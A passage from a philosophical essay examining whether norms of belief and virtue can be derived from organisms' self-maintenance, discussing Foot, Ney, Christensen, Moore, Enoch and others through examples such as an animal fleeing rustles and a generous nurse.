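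The conclusion may well be true, but it only states a precondition for reasoning, so we can't derive norms of reasoning from it. Creatures without goals might be unable to reason from principles even if goals have nothing to do with which inferences are valid. Similarly, a singer needs lungs, but lungs don't determine which notes are flat.

### A rustle in the grass

An animal hears a rustle, which comes from a predator with probability 0.05. If there is a predator and the animal stays, the loss is 100. If there is no predator and the animal runs, the loss is 1, for the wasted energy and interrupted meal. We assume that running from a real predator always works, and we count the loss in that case as zero.

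| | Predator (0.05) | No predator (0.95) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flee | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Stay | 100 | 0 | 5 |

Over 100 rustles, an animal that always ran would lose about 95 units, and one that always stayed would lose about 500. So the animal should run, even though there is no predator 95 times in 100. Running is better whenever the probability of a predator is above 1 in 101, the point at which the two expected losses are equal.

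Suppose the animal runs because an inner alarm, which represents "predator", goes off at every rustle. The alarm is false 95 per cent of the time, but the animal still does exactly what it should, so good action doesn't require a true "predator" signal.

It doesn't need a false one either. A second animal might put the chance of a predator at 5 per cent, weigh the costs and run. Its estimate is calibrated, meaning that a predator is there about 5 times in every 100 that it makes this estimate. The two animals behave identically and survive equally well, though one is nearly always wrong about predators and the other is right about the odds. The example shows that this difference in accuracy can have no effect on survival, not that error improves it.

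The calibrated animal gains an advantage when the stakes change. Suppose both animals are starving, and leaving their food would mean a loss of 10. Running then has an expected loss of 9.5, while staying has an expected loss of 5. The calibrated animal stays and eats, but the other runs because its alarm is set for the usual losses. A creature that uses the same information for many purposes does better if it estimates the odds accurately and keeps them separate from the stakes. This is probably the best argument for deriving a norm of accuracy from survival.

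To maintain itself, an animal only has to get probabilities roughly right. An animal that badly overestimates the chance of a predator, putting it at 30 per cent, will still act as a calibrated animal would unless the loss from running is between about 5 and 43 units. If that loss is never more than 5, the error never changes what the animal does, so it isn't a failure of self-maintenance.

Successful action does not require consistency either. An animal that put the chance of a predator at 0.05 and the chance of no predator at 0.5 would be incoherent, because the two should add up to 1, but it would still run. A gambler with probabilities like these will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but an animal that is never offered such bets avoids this loss.

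The example also challenges Okrent's argument that successful agents must mostly perceive accurately. The animal comes to no harm in any of its 100 runs, yet 95 of its alarms are false. Okrent sensibly allows that some *kinds* of action may usually fail, provided that most of what the agent does succeeds. But then the general link between success and accuracy does not show whether any particular belief meets a standard of truth.

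### What a biological function can demand

Tyler Burge argued in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that there is a "root mismatch" between biological success and accurate representation. An animal that registers a predator but stands still gets eaten anyway. Graham, in The Function of Perception, quotes Burge's conclusion that a so-called predator detector has the function of starting avoidance behaviour, and that detection by itself contributes nothing to survival. Burge counts accuracy as a natural norm rather than a human convention, in that it applies to a perception regardless of anyone's attitude to it, but he thinks it is different from any norm that biology supplies.

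Bickhard's account of function suggests a further difference between function and truth. He points out in *Interactive Knowing* that a parasite's heartbeat is functional for the parasite and dysfunctional for its host. But a true belief about how fast that heart is beating isn't true for one of them and false for the other.

Graham restates Burge's argument in a general form: selection doesn't favour accuracy for its own sake, and an effect of a trait is its function only if selection favours that effect for its own sake, so accuracy cannot be a function. Graham accepts the first premise but rejects the second, which would rule out almost every function. Pumping blood helps an animal only if the blood carries something its cells need, but pumping is still the heart's function. Graham thinks that the accuracy of human vision likewise helps people survive, since it lets them recognise dangers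 that are still far away.

Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, considers an animal that flees at every sound. If we say that it represents only "sound nearby", it is never wrong, but Vicente sees that this only postpones the problem, because false alarms about whatever the animal represents could be good for it too. He accepts that a state can represent badly while it guides behaviour well, but denies that this makes accuracy non-biological. Following Fred Dretske, he suggests that selection can give one state two functions. An inner state that tends to occur when there is danger becomes linked to fleeing, and because the link helps the animal, the state acquires the functions of causing flight and indicating danger. It can then fail at one while it succeeds at the other. Similarly, a temperature detector acquires the function of indicating temperature when we build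 it into a thermostat.

Graham and Vicente show that accuracy *can* be a biological function, but how much accuracy that function requires is a separate question. In the rustle example, selection would favour an alarm that missed few predators and didn't go off so often that running away did more harm than good. Running does at least as much good as harm if at least one in 101 warnings is real. An alarm that meets this standard has nothing wrong with it, even if 99 in 100 of its warnings are false.

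John Haugeland made this point in his essay *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998). He imagined birds that have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the yellow ones where they live are poisonous. A healthy bird that avoids a harmless yellow butterfly is working as it should. Haugeland saw no basis for saying that it has also mistaken the butterfly for a poisonous one, since its biological function is only to avoid yellow butterflies. On his view, biological functions set no standard of truth beyond what works.

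An interactivist can remove the mismatch between truth and success by replying that the critics are wrong about what the alarm represents. On Bickhard's account, it indicates an interaction and its outcome, namely that running will end in safety, which is true all 100 times. Okrent can reply similarly, since he takes a belief's content to be the conditions under which the action would succeed, and running succeeds whether or not there is a predator.

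The drawback is that the animal no longer has a belief about predators. It may have a second indication, that staying will end in injury, which would be false 95 times in 100. But the animal never stays, so it never discovers the error, just as the bird never tastes the harmless butterfly. An animal that avoids something can't find out whether it needed to, so Bickhard's step 5 doesn't help with errors of this kind.

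A better interactivist reply is that anticipations need not be about food or danger. Bickhard proposes a way they could extend to numbers. If one system tries an action three times before giving up, a second system that interacts with the first as the first interacts with the world could come to represent the property of happening three times. The bookkeeper's arithmetic would have to depend on something like this. When she checks her 308 by adding 17 × 20 to 17 × 4, she anticipates the same answer but gets 408, and so detects an error without reference to her survival.

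But suppose she also makes a slip in the check and gets 308 again. All her anticipations have come true, and the answer is still wrong. Bickhard could say that a belief involves many more anticipations than anyone acts on, and that hers is false because she would reach 408 if she laid out 24 rows of 17 coins and counted them. This is plausible, and it gives a standard close to truth, but her life doesn't require her to meet that standard, since she will never lay out the coins. Self-maintenance may explain how creatures came to anticipate things, but not why an anticipation that nobody will ever test should count as a failure.

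### Christensen on what is good for the whole person

Christensen offers a way to accept this result. His *Natural sources of normativity* (2012) starts from Joseph Raz's view that facts are normative if they give people reasons, which people respond to by reasoning. Christensen thinks this is a special case of how facts can matter to any autonomous system. They can affect how well the system maintains itself, and it responds by regulating itself.

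He argues that the two kinds of response work together. A person who knows that some food is poisonous will leave it alone. A person who doesn't know may eat it, then vomit when the body detects the poison. People also learn from the nausea what to avoid next time. Thought and vomiting respond to the same fact, so it would be odd if only one of them were responding to a reason.

The example supports him, but it is a favourable one, because the belief is about something that matters to the body. A mistake in long multiplication produces no bodily response of this kind.

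Christensen's account has one clear advantage over the view, usually credited to Hume, that what people ought to do depends only on what they want. On that view, we can criticize someone whose desires conflict, but not someone whose desires are consistent and foolish. Christensen treats desires as proxies for what is actually good for a person, much as sugar is a proxy for a bacterium's survival, so even consistent desires can be wrong. On this account, someone with a steady, untroubled craving for a drug that is destroying them wants the wrong thing.

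He uses the story of Joe to work out what this implies for thinking. Joe is a fighter pilot who loses much of the right front part of his brain in a crash. Doctors of the late twenty-first century can regrow the tissue, but they have to decide what to train it for. To fly again, Joe needs excellent spatial memory and control of movement. To become a writer, as he had thought of doing after the military, he needs other skills, such as a good grasp of emotions and social life. In either case, he needs working memory and the ability to reason, because he can't think competently without them. What counts as good functioning in a part of Joe's brain depends on what would be best for Joe as a whole.

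This gives general reasons to be able to think well. It is less clear that it gives anyone a reason to get a particular thing right. Christensen discusses this question using the example of Matilda, who tells terrible lies. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi had used Matilda to argue that calling something a horse is correct only if it is a horse, but that this doesn't oblige anyone to use the word correctly. Christensen agrees that there is no standing obligation. He compares the norms of meaning to the rules of a game of rational thought and communication. Matilda needn't play it on every occasion, but she would cease to be a thinker if she were never rational, so she has to be rational "at least some of the time".

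This requirement is weak, since a person who reasons carefully six days a week and believes whatever she likes on the seventh will remain a thinker. Christensen accepts that whether Matilda should follow the rules on a given occasion depends on her circumstances. He also admits that he still needs an account, neither circular nor merely stipulated, of what makes one state of a whole system better than another. Until he has one, the doctors can't infer from facts about Joe's self-maintenance that he would be better off as a writer.

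### Choosing well and believing truly

The derivation works best for means-end rationality, the requirement to take the means to one's ends. Suppose the animal correctly judges the odds and what it stands to lose, but stays put anyway. Its goal of staying alive is enough on its own to make that a bad choice, because running was the better means. Okrent also argues that a creature that hardly ever took the means to its goals wouldn't count as having those goals. Some means-end rationality is therefore part of having a purpose, so if organisms have purposes, they are subject to this norm.

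Even here there is a gap. Papineau (1999) writes that he first assumed naturalists could take such oughts for granted, but came to see that they need explaining too. A person, unlike the animal, can also give up the goal. If only a taxi will get her to the airport in time for her plane, it seems she ought to take one. But as Christensen points out in discussing Hattiangadi, perhaps she ought instead to give up the trip and look after her sick parent.

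Norms of belief differ because they apply even when error is harmless. If the bookkeeper multiplies 17 by 24 to pass the time, gets 308 and throws the paper away, her answer is wrong even though the mistake hasn't set back any of her goals. A defender can again reply that the habit of calculating correctly benefits her over a lifetime, but a habit of calculating correctly only when it matters would benefit her at least as much and take less effort.

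Useful errors are harder still to accommodate. Imagine a patient with a disease from which 30 people in 100 recover. If she is confident of recovering, she will keep up an unpleasant treatment, and her chances will rise to 40 in 100. Confidence is good for her by every standard that self-maintenance supplies. Christensen could conclude that she ought to be confident and that she breaks only a rule of the thinking game. But the usefulness of her belief can't settle whether it is true. When she asks herself whether she will recover, she can count the benefit of confidence as evidence only to the extent that it raises her chances, and at 40 in 100 she still probably won't recover.

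## Virtues treated as biological functions

Step 4 of the argument extends biological norms to morality. A defender can argue for this step without relying on norms of belief, by claiming that kindness is a trait in good working order and cruelty is a defect, as short sight is a defect of the eyes.

### Wolves, oaks and cruel people

The philosopher Philippa Foot defended this view in her book *Natural Goodness* (2001). Ney quotes an interview in which she traced her interest in ethics to 1945, when news of the concentration camps reached her at Oxford. Leading theories of the time held that moral judgements only express attitudes. Foot thought that if these theories were right, telling a Nazi that he was wrong would have no substance. She found a better model for moral judgements in what people say about plants and animals.

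The model depends on an odd kind of generalization that Michael Thompson described. "Bobcats breed in the spring" is true even though some bobcats don't, and it isn't a claim about how many do. If a bobcat fails to breed in the spring, we conclude that something is wrong with the bobcat, not with the generalization. Foot added that a feature sets a standard only if it plays a part in the animal's way of life. A peacock's bright tail sets one, because it attracts mates, but the blue patch on a blue tit's head does not.

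On Foot's account, a wolf that does not join the hunt is defective because wolves hunt in packs. Human beings live by acting for reasons and depend on one another, so a person who is unmoved by someone else's pain has a defective will. The defect need not harm the individual that has it, since a wolf that skips the hunt and eats from the kill may be the best fed in the pack. Foot's standard therefore comes from how a species lives, not from what keeps an individual alive.

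Critics reply that biologists do not use such a standard, and that the one they do use gives the wrong results. In *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, Moosavi discusses William FitzPatrick's example of male elephant seals, which fight for control of a harem and are sometimes injured or killed. Selection favoured the genes behind the fighting because seals that fight leave more offspring. On an evolutionary account, fighting is therefore a function whether or not it is good for the seal. Other critics point out that selection may have favoured infanticide and hostility to outsiders in humans.

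In *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, Moosavi turns these objections into a dilemma. Foot needs her standard to be part of nature and to agree with morality. If she defines it by evolution, it is part of nature but may recommend infanticide. If she defines it to fit morality, it is hard to see what makes it natural. Micah Lott, who defends Foot, answers that the human way of life is to act on practical reason, and that we don't learn what is reasonable from evolutionary psychology. Moosavi replies that norms of practical reason are no more obviously natural than moral norms are.

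### What Moosavi takes from biology

Moosavi thinks the organizational account serves Foot better because it is based on what a part does for the living organism rather than what it did for its ancestors' genes. Ney describes one of her examples, a real goat called Hopper who was born without front legs. His body and behaviour developed so that he could get around rather like a kangaroo. Selection never favoured this gait in goats, but it seems to have a function for Hopper.

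She also argues that the organizational account needs the idea of an organism's flourishing. Without it, anxiety that keeps itself going would count as functional. Like Peter McLaughlin, she excludes such anxiety because it doesn't benefit the anxious person. If she is right, biologists who ascribe functions of this kind already use the idea of flourishing that Foot needed.

Moosavi denies that biologists could therefore work out what virtue is. They must already have some conception of what it is for the organism to live well before they can ascribe functions, and a full account of living well falls outside biology. This protects her from the infanticide objection, but it also means that we can't use biology to judge cruelty. She claims that virtue is good in a human being in the same sense as deep roots are good in an oak. A torturer could accept this claim and still insist that he is flourishing.

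Ney doubts that biology needs even this much. Goats probably have an evolved capacity to develop ways of moving that suit their bodies, so a selectionist can say that Hopper's gait has a function derived from that capacity. Ney adds that nothing else in biology depends on calling the gait functional. That may be true, though a vet deciding whether to correct the gait would have to know that it helps Hopper.

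### Ney's dilemma

Ney wants ethics to be more closely connected to biology. He worries that ethics might be like astrology. Astrologers also argued for their claims about the world, but they never settled their disagreements the way researchers in successful sciences do. One way to answer this worry is to show that moral judgements are about something biologists study.

But a close connection risks placing some way of being human beyond ethical criticism, a mistake Ney calls "hypostatisation". The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, for example, based ethics on the survival of the fittest and concluded that helping the "unworthy" to multiply makes each generation worse. Someone could accept everything Spencer said about fitness and still ask why they should promote it, but that question has no point if right action simply is what promotes fitness.

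Foot and Thompson try to avoid the mistake by separating their judgements about living things from scientific biology. Ney argues that many versions of their view still contain the mistake, and that the separation leaves them unable to answer the comparison with astrology. Thompson relies on ordinary thinking about living things, which includes the rule that an animal's parents belong to its own species. Applied repeatedly, the rule implies that every ancestor of an elephant was an elephant, which is false. Ordinary thinking about living things therefore needs correction from biology and can't serve as an independent foundation for ethics.

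### Bare functions, regulated functions and levels

Ney proposes that virtues are character traits that perform regulated functions. A trait has a *bare* function if it consistently contributes to self-maintenance. It has a *regulated* function if another part of the organism also responds when that contribution fails. Someone who tears a tendon feels pain and changes how they walk until it hurts less, so the tendon's function is regulated. On Ney's account, only a trait with a regulated function can malfunction.

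A trait can contribute at several levels:

- **Body:** caution prevents injuries.
- **Mind:** Ney treats the mind as a partly self-maintaining system, which can break down while the body survives. Friendship and pleasure help to keep it going.
- **Lineage:** devotion to one's children helps them survive. Teaching can also pass on beliefs and habits to people who aren't relatives.
- **"Quasi-lineage":** this is Ney's term for a wider group whose members have a similar organization, such as all human beings or all sentient animals.

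The levels can conflict. Drinking wine with friends may be good for the mind and bad for the liver. Ney holds that there is no exchange rate between levels, and argues for this partly by imagining people who live for one level alone. The "health freak" would put his own longevity first. The "brood parent" would try to leave as many surviving descendants as possible, and might resort to sexual violence if he couldn't find a mate. A formula that counted one year of a person's life as equal to 10,000 years of their lineage's might avoid such results, but would still make it pointless to ask whether living by the formula was the best way to live.

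Choosing between the levels requires something else, which Ney identifies as ethical inquiry. This is the thinking and arguing people do about how to act and what sort of person to be. Such inquiry is itself a regulating system. For example, someone who concludes that they have been cowardly can make themselves stay when they want to run. Unlike shivering, which regulates only body temperature, ethical inquiry can favour any of the levels. It also helps at all of them by keeping a person's competing impulses from undermining each other.

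### A generous nurse

Suppose a nurse gives a fifth of her pay to feed strangers abroad. She puts off dental treatment and lives in a damp flat, so she will probably die a little younger than if she kept the money.

| Level | If she gives | If she keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Slightly worse health | Better health |
| Mind | Satisfaction, some money worries | Comfort, some guilt |
| Lineage | Less for her children | More for her children |
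| Other human beings | Several people survive | No benefit |

Generosity and acquisitiveness each do better at some level, so both can have a bare function. Without an exchange rate between levels, neither is worse overall. Generosity is the virtue in her case because it is regulated. In some months she would rather keep the money, but she reminds herself of what she thinks she owes and sends it anyway. Her ethical inquiry has responded to a failure of generosity, which gives her generosity a regulated function. Sending nothing one month simply because she doesn't feel like it would therefore be a malfunction.

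Other regulating systems may also influence her. Fear of poverty might push her towards keeping the money, and sympathy towards giving it away. Ney thinks that each of these systems serves only its own level, so she still needs ethical inquiry to decide between the two.

The bottom row of the table is the weakest. The organizational account requires maintenance to be mutual, but the strangers do nothing to maintain the nurse's generosity. Ney replies that the account already had to accommodate reproduction. He thinks helping a daughter, a nephew, a stranger and another mammal differ only in degree, since all of them are organized more or less like the helper.

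But Saborido and colleagues connected parents with offspring through the material that passes between them, not through resemblance. Repairing one of two identical printers does not maintain the other. Shared ancestry does physically connect the nurse with the strangers, but it also connects her with the bacteria in their drinking water. If she is to count as maintaining the strangers' organization and not the bacteria's, it must be because she resembles the strangers, and Ney doesn't explain why helping something similar to oneself should count as *self*-maintenance.

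### How ethical inquiry can go wrong

One of the nurse's colleagues thinks about the same question and decides to keep everything he earns. By the definition so far, acquisitiveness is a virtue in him. Ney sees that because almost any trait helps at some level, almost any conclusion would make itself true, and nobody would have a reason to think carefully. This is his dilemma in a new form. If biology fixes the trade-offs between levels, one way of living is beyond criticism, and if it doesn't, ethical inquiry looks trivial.

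Ney answers that a trait is a virtue if the person's ethical inquiry *would* regulate for it when working as well as it could. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn decides that he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. On Ney's account, whether Huck's sympathy is a virtue depends on what he would have concluded if he had reasoned better. If it depended on his actual conclusion, his sympathy would be a malfunction.

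Ethical inquiry has only a bare function, because no higher system regulates it. Its function is to let people pursue their goals without sabotaging themselves and to help them cooperate. Ney derives several constraints from this:

- People should not change their moral judgements arbitrarily, or hold judgements that contradict each other.
- It must be possible to live by the judgements.
- Living by them should leave a person reasonably healthy and content, unless the sacrifice brings others a very large benefit.
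- People should usually be able to share their judgements with others without defeating their own purposes.

These constraints do rule some things out. For example, a swindler can't tell his victims that he thinks swindling is a virtue. But the constraints also favour people who pursue goals consistently and work well with others. A monk who hopes to stop pursuing goals might ask why that is the right sort of person to be. Ney could reply that even the monk needs consistency to keep up his way of life. That is probably true of most monks, but if Ney uses it to dismiss the question, he has himself put one way of being human beyond criticism.

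The nurse's colleague seems to satisfy the constraints, since he can openly say that he keeps what he earns. Ney argues that everyone's ethical inquiry, if it worked as well as possible, would still endorse charity. Helping the neediest keeps the peace, and anyone might become needy. Suppose a donation lowers a comfortable person's well-being by 1 unit and raises a destitute person's by 30, and the colleague has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming destitute. If he gives when comfortable and receives when destitute, his expected loss is 0.9 and his expected gain is 3, so he should want the practice to exist.

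Ney adds that someone who endorsed charity in public but rejected it in private would risk their reputation and lose other people's honest help in thinking about how to live. This is a reasonable argument for a welfare scheme that the colleague might need one day. It is a weaker argument for the nurse's giving, because her money goes to people who will never be able to help her or riot where she lives.

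Ney makes a similar argument about slavery. Enslavers can't have an honest moral discussion with the people they enslave, so they lose what those people could have taught them. They also have to fear revolt and poisoning. Ney concludes that ethical inquiry at its best would condemn slavery in any society. He cites these harms to enslavers to try to show, from outside the moral argument, that there must be reasons a decent person would give for opposing slavery. He doesn't offer the harms themselves as those reasons.

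That distinction is fair, but the argument still depends on how much slavery harmed those who practiced it. Slave societies lasted for centuries, and many enslavers pursued their goals very effectively. If the harm had been small enough, Ney's argument would have failed, but slavery would have been just as wrong.

### From survival to egoism

Ho (2017), in *A Defense of Egoism*, also starts with what living things do to stay alive, but concludes that self-interest is the only standard of right action. Ho argues that every living thing has only one end, survival. Growth serves that end because it is a form of self-sustenance, and self-sustenance is survival. Reproducing and helping others are not ends for a living thing, because facts outside it are irrelevant to its end. Ho infers that a person's well-being consists only in survival.

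On this view, the nurse ought to keep her money unless giving it away helps her survive. Ho rejects Foot and Thompson's claim that the species sets the standard, so the wolf that eats without hunting counts as doing well. Ho also disagrees here with Ayn Rand, who based her own egoism on survival but seems to have thought that a thing's end depends on its kind.

Ney and Ho disagree about whose maintenance counts. If we kept only the top row of the nurse's table, Ney's account would imply that we should live like the health freak, which is close to what Ho recommends. If Ho also counted the bottom row, the argument for egoism would fail. Ney has a biological reason to look beyond the individual, since ovaries would otherwise have no function. But Ho could grant that ovaries have a function and still deny that reproduction is an end for the animal. As with the honeybee and her colony, the facts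 about self-maintenance don't settle whose maintenance counts.

They also disagree about what ethical deliberation does. Ho holds that the end is fixed before anyone deliberates, so people deliberate only about the means. Ney holds that deliberation helps determine which contributions count. Ney would object that Ho puts one way of living beyond criticism. A patient might refuse a treatment that would give her another year because she wants to spend her last months at home. She doesn't seem to have misunderstood anything about biology. Her case supports Ney, but it relies on a judgement about what makes a life worth living.

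Besides the argument from survival, Ho argues that egoism fits widely accepted intuitions about how to live.

### The judgements Ney starts with

Ney openly relies on moral judgements that he has not derived from biology. He thinks people begin ethical inquiry with the judgements they already hold and revise them under the constraints, which he compares to rebuilding a boat at sea. On his account, these starting judgements help to determine what is virtuous for the people who hold them, whereas scientists' starting beliefs don't affect how the planets move. He accepts the resulting relativism but thinks the constraints limit it.

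He also relies on moral judgements in choosing his definition. He rejects the view that only the health freak's life is virtuous because that view seems unacceptable. He uses quasi-lineages to make room for impartial virtues such as charity to strangers, and says that failing to accommodate the commonly accepted virtues would count against his account. This is a sensible way to test a theory of ethics, but if he has adjusted the biological definition to fit what people already think about charity, the fit is no evidence that biology supports charity.

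Ney can say more about Kant's witness than most defenders of self-maintenance. He assesses character traits rather than single acts, so a trait can be a virtue even on an occasion when it gets someone killed. He also allows that sacrificing one's life to save others may be virtuous. Honesty helps people cooperate, and perhaps the witness's refusal simply expresses honesty.

But he could have had a slightly different trait, honesty except when threatened with death, which would help other people nearly as much and be far safer for him. One argument for the stricter trait is that a ruler who expects everyone to lie under threat has more reason to make threats. However, one man's refusal will hardly change what rulers expect, and it may not save the accused, because the ruler can find another witness.

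The stricter trait is better for others and the safer one is better for him, so on Ney's account the witness has to choose through his own ethical inquiry, starting from what he and his community already believe about lying. If they believe an honest man would refuse to lie, he probably ought to refuse. A witness from a community that excuses lies told under threat could reason just as well and correctly conclude that he ought to lie.

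## Whether a reasoner can reject the norms of its own life

Either witness could also ask why he should act on what his ethical inquiry concludes. If Ney is right, such inquiry helps people keep going, but someone who can reason can ask why keeping going should decide what they do. A bacterium can't ask this, and neither can Foot's wolf, which is defective if it stays behind while the pack hunts.

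The philosopher John McDowell's essay *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995) imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It can now think of things to do besides what comes naturally to wolves, such as dawdling through the hunt and still taking a share of the meat. If somebody tells it that wolves need to hunt together, it can agree and still ask why it should join in.

The wolf could be making any of these points:

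- It knows what wolves need, but this doesn't make it want to hunt.
- The word "good" doesn't mean "what wolves need".
- The fact that it ought to hunt, if there is such a fact, can't be a fact about what wolves need.
- It has no reason to live as wolves do.

Philosophers often treat these points as one, but answering one may not answer the others. A wolf could love hunting and still see no reason to hunt. And if "good" turned out to mean "what wolves need", the wolf could reply that it then has no reason to be good.

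### Knowing the need and not caring

McDowell's story works best as a point about motivation. An ordinary wolf runs when the pack runs, but a reasoning wolf can notice the urge to run and decide against it. The reasoning wolf also can't infer what it needs from what wolves need. Similarly, in Elizabeth Anscombe's example, nobody can infer how many teeth they have from "Human beings have 32 teeth".

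McDowell thought that people do have reason to be good. In his view, upbringing gives them a "second nature", which lets them see reasons for honesty or courage that they would never see through biology alone. If he is right, self-maintenance has little to do with those reasons.

Ney thinks biology can explain more. On the more ambitious of his two accounts of moral motivation, a creature that represents something as good for its self-maintenance must normally be disposed to seek it, because otherwise its inner state would not represent the thing as good for it. He allows for exceptions. For example, Anu sees a ball flying towards someone in a funhouse mirror and doesn't duck, because she doesn't realize that she is that person. A smoker who knows that smokers tend to get ill may think about his own risk in the same detached way.

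The wolf may think about its needs with detachment, as if it had read about them in a book. But it may simply have noticed that it will eat just as well if it dawdles, in which case it isn't failing to take a danger to itself seriously. Ney's less ambitious account assumes that people typically want to be virtuous and explains this desire partly by evolution. That might explain why most people do their share, but it doesn't show that the desire should take priority when it conflicts with another.

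### Whether "good" could mean "good for survival"

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) proposed a way to test any definition of "good". One definition he considered is that good things are the ones we desire to desire. If that were what the word meant, anyone who asked whether it was good to desire to desire wealth would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire wealth. Nobody who asks this question has anything so complicated in mind, and the question stays open even after we have agreed that people do desire to desire wealth.

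Moore also doubted that we should pursue health because it is natural, if "natural" means what is normal for an organism or helps preserve it. He asked whether the excellence of Socrates or Shakespeare was normal.

If "good" meant "helps to keep the organism going", a lie that saved the witness's life would be good by definition. He would then be confused if he wondered whether it was good, but he doesn't seem to be.

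In the book's opening chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore limits what this argument proves. Jeremy Bentham held that the greatest happiness is the right end of human action. Moore says that this principle "may be true all the same", but that Bentham can't support it by defining "right" as "conducive to happiness". By the same reasoning, survival might still be good, or even the only good, and Moore's argument counts only against attempts to establish this by definition.

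The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out several weaknesses that critics have found in the argument. The argument deals with one definition at a time, so a better definition might survive. People may also use a word competently without fully grasping its content, so a correct definition could surprise them. Moore's defenders answer that the surprise should wear off. Once people accept a correct definition, they see that it only spells out what they already meant, and this doesn't seem to happen with definitions of "good", however long people think about them.

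The most influential reply to Moore is that two different concepts can refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. Mossio and colleagues can therefore accept everything Moore proved about meaning and still identify norms with conditions of existence.

Derek Parfit thought that the concept of water has a gap that the concept of goodness lacks. Water is whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, and chemists filled the gap by finding out that H₂O explains it.

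The cases we call "malfunction" may well have something underlying them. Doctors could tell that some kidneys were failing before anyone could say exactly what the failure was, and the organizational account might supply the answer. The witness, however, wants to know what to do, not what underlies a familiar pattern of events.

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a different problem for the comparison with water. To adapt their example, imagine reasoning bees whose use of "ought" follows what keeps the colony going, and hermits whose use follows what keeps the individual going. The bees say that a guard ought to sting an intruder, the hermits say that she ought not to, and they seem to be disagreeing. People on a planet whose lakes contained some other liquid, by contrast, could call it "water" without disagreeing with us. If "ought" worked in the same way, the bees and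 the hermits would both be right, because they would be talking about different things. A defender could insist that they are, but this is harder to believe about "ought" than about a word like "malfunction".

### Facts that seem too different

David Enoch, a philosopher who believes in moral facts but denies that they are natural facts, thinks that the obstacle would remain even if we set words and concepts aside. Francén and Moberger (2023), in *The limits of the just-too-different argument*, quote his claim that "No natural fact by itself can have normative force", and set out his reasoning like this:

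1. Normative facts are just too different from natural facts.
2. If they are that different, they are not natural facts.
3. So normative facts are not natural facts.

If Enoch's argument succeeds, the ought can't be a kind of biological norm. Corti objected that defenders of self-maintenance had left out a step between needs and oughts, whereas Enoch's claim implies that facts about needs could never amount to an ought. His argument is compatible with the claim that only living things can be subject to oughts, since a precondition can be very different from what it makes possible.

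The argument depends entirely on its first premise, an intuition that Enoch concedes is more or less his whole case against naturalistic accounts. The intuition is strong. For example, the fact that a drug would lower a patient's blood pressure seems different in kind from the fact that she ought to take it.

But Francén and Moberger argue that the intuition counts against non-natural normative facts as well. Suppose natural facts are those that people can discover by observation and experiment. The fact that 7 is a prime number is then non-natural, but it gives no more guidance about what to do than a blood pressure reading does. So normative facts seem just too different from non-natural facts too. By Enoch's reasoning, they would be neither natural nor non-natural, and so there would be no normative facts. Francén and Moberger think the same problem arises for any positive, independent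 way of distinguishing natural from non-natural facts. They also deny that treating normative facts as a category of their own would rescue the argument.

This helps a defender of self-maintenance only a little. If the intuition is reliable, it counts against oughts of every kind, and if it isn't, someone still has to show that the ought is a biological fact.

Some critics put the objection in terms of authority, saying that no natural fact could have the authority of a real ought. *Normative Naturalism on Its Own Terms* (2021) replies that this depends on what "authority" means. Some accounts are too weak to support the objection, and many of the stronger ones beg the question. For example, facts about kidneys can be authoritative if the word just means "able to give advice that promotes someone's ends". But a critic who takes it to mean "binding in a way that no natural fact could be" has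 assumed the conclusion.

In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, Korsgaard (2025) gives an account on which we may not have to choose between natural and non-natural facts. Her starting point is close to the biologists'. Everything good is good *for* someone, usually a person or another animal, so the good came into existence with life. But she holds that what is good for someone has no normative force until we look at it as agents, who have to decide what to aim at. When an agent calls something good, full stop, the word stands for whatever solves the practical problem of which ends to pursue, not for a feature of the thing. A steely heart and a steady aim are good for someone who hopes to earn a living as an assassin, but nobody has to conclude that they should help him develop them.

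On this account, the wolf's question makes sense because finding out what keeps wolves alive isn't the same as deciding what to do. Biology still matters, since nothing would be worth aiming at without creatures for whom things could go well or badly. Life is therefore a precondition for there being anything one ought to do, but that doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to follow the norms of their own life.

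### Asking ethical inquiry about itself

In *Why Be a Good Human Being?* (2014), Micah Lott calls the request for a reason to live by the human way of life the "authority-of-nature challenge". As Ney explains it, people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and they can also step back from the human way of life as a whole. Foot described what counts as good within that way of life, but this doesn't show that anyone has a reason to live by it. Someone could ask for that reason even if they badly wanted to live as humans do and Foot was right about what "good" means.

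Foot's defenders might answer that reason has a function in human life that doesn't include questioning that life, so questioning it is a sign of a defect. Ney rejects this answer because it can persuade only someone who already has a reason to live a characteristically human life. And reason is the ability to treat considerations as reasons, which includes asking why a given consideration should count as one, so a mind that couldn't ask this would be defective.

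Ney accepts that his own account faces the challenge too, since anyone can ask whether facts about biological function should determine what they do. His first reply is that people can use ethical inquiry to ask whether they should want to be virtuous and act on their moral judgements. He thinks that nearly everyone whose inquiry worked well would answer yes, for two reasons. People tend to approve of the desire for virtue before they inquire, because natural selection and upbringing favour it, and they shouldn't abandon a judgement arbitrarily. The desire also leads people to do more virtuous things and fewer vicious ones, as most virtues do, so it would be inconsistent not to count it as a virtue.

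He concedes that this is "uncomfortably circular". Some circularity may be unavoidable, since someone who doubts her own reasoning can check it only by reasoning. An outlook can still fail this check. For example, a person who believes that nobody should ever act on a principle can't consistently act on that principle.

A bad outlook can pass when judged by its own standards. A miser who asks, by a miser's standards, whether it is good to care so much about money will find that it is. Ney could say that the miser's inquiry isn't working well. On his account, inquiry works well when it helps people cooperate and pursue their goals without sabotaging themselves, but the doubter wants to know why that should be the test. Ney's explanation of why people approve of virtue makes the problem slightly worse. If selection and upbringing would have produced this approval whether or not it was justified,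 then people's starting out with it is weak evidence that it is justified.

### Whether the doubter relies on what she doubts

Ney intends his second reply for people who want support from outside the circle, and he describes it as speculative. It goes roughly like this:

1. An organism's inner states are about something only because of their role in its self-maintenance.
2. So a person's judgements about what serves her self-maintenance must normally move her to act. If they never did, they would not be about anything.
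3. Moral judgements are judgements of this kind.
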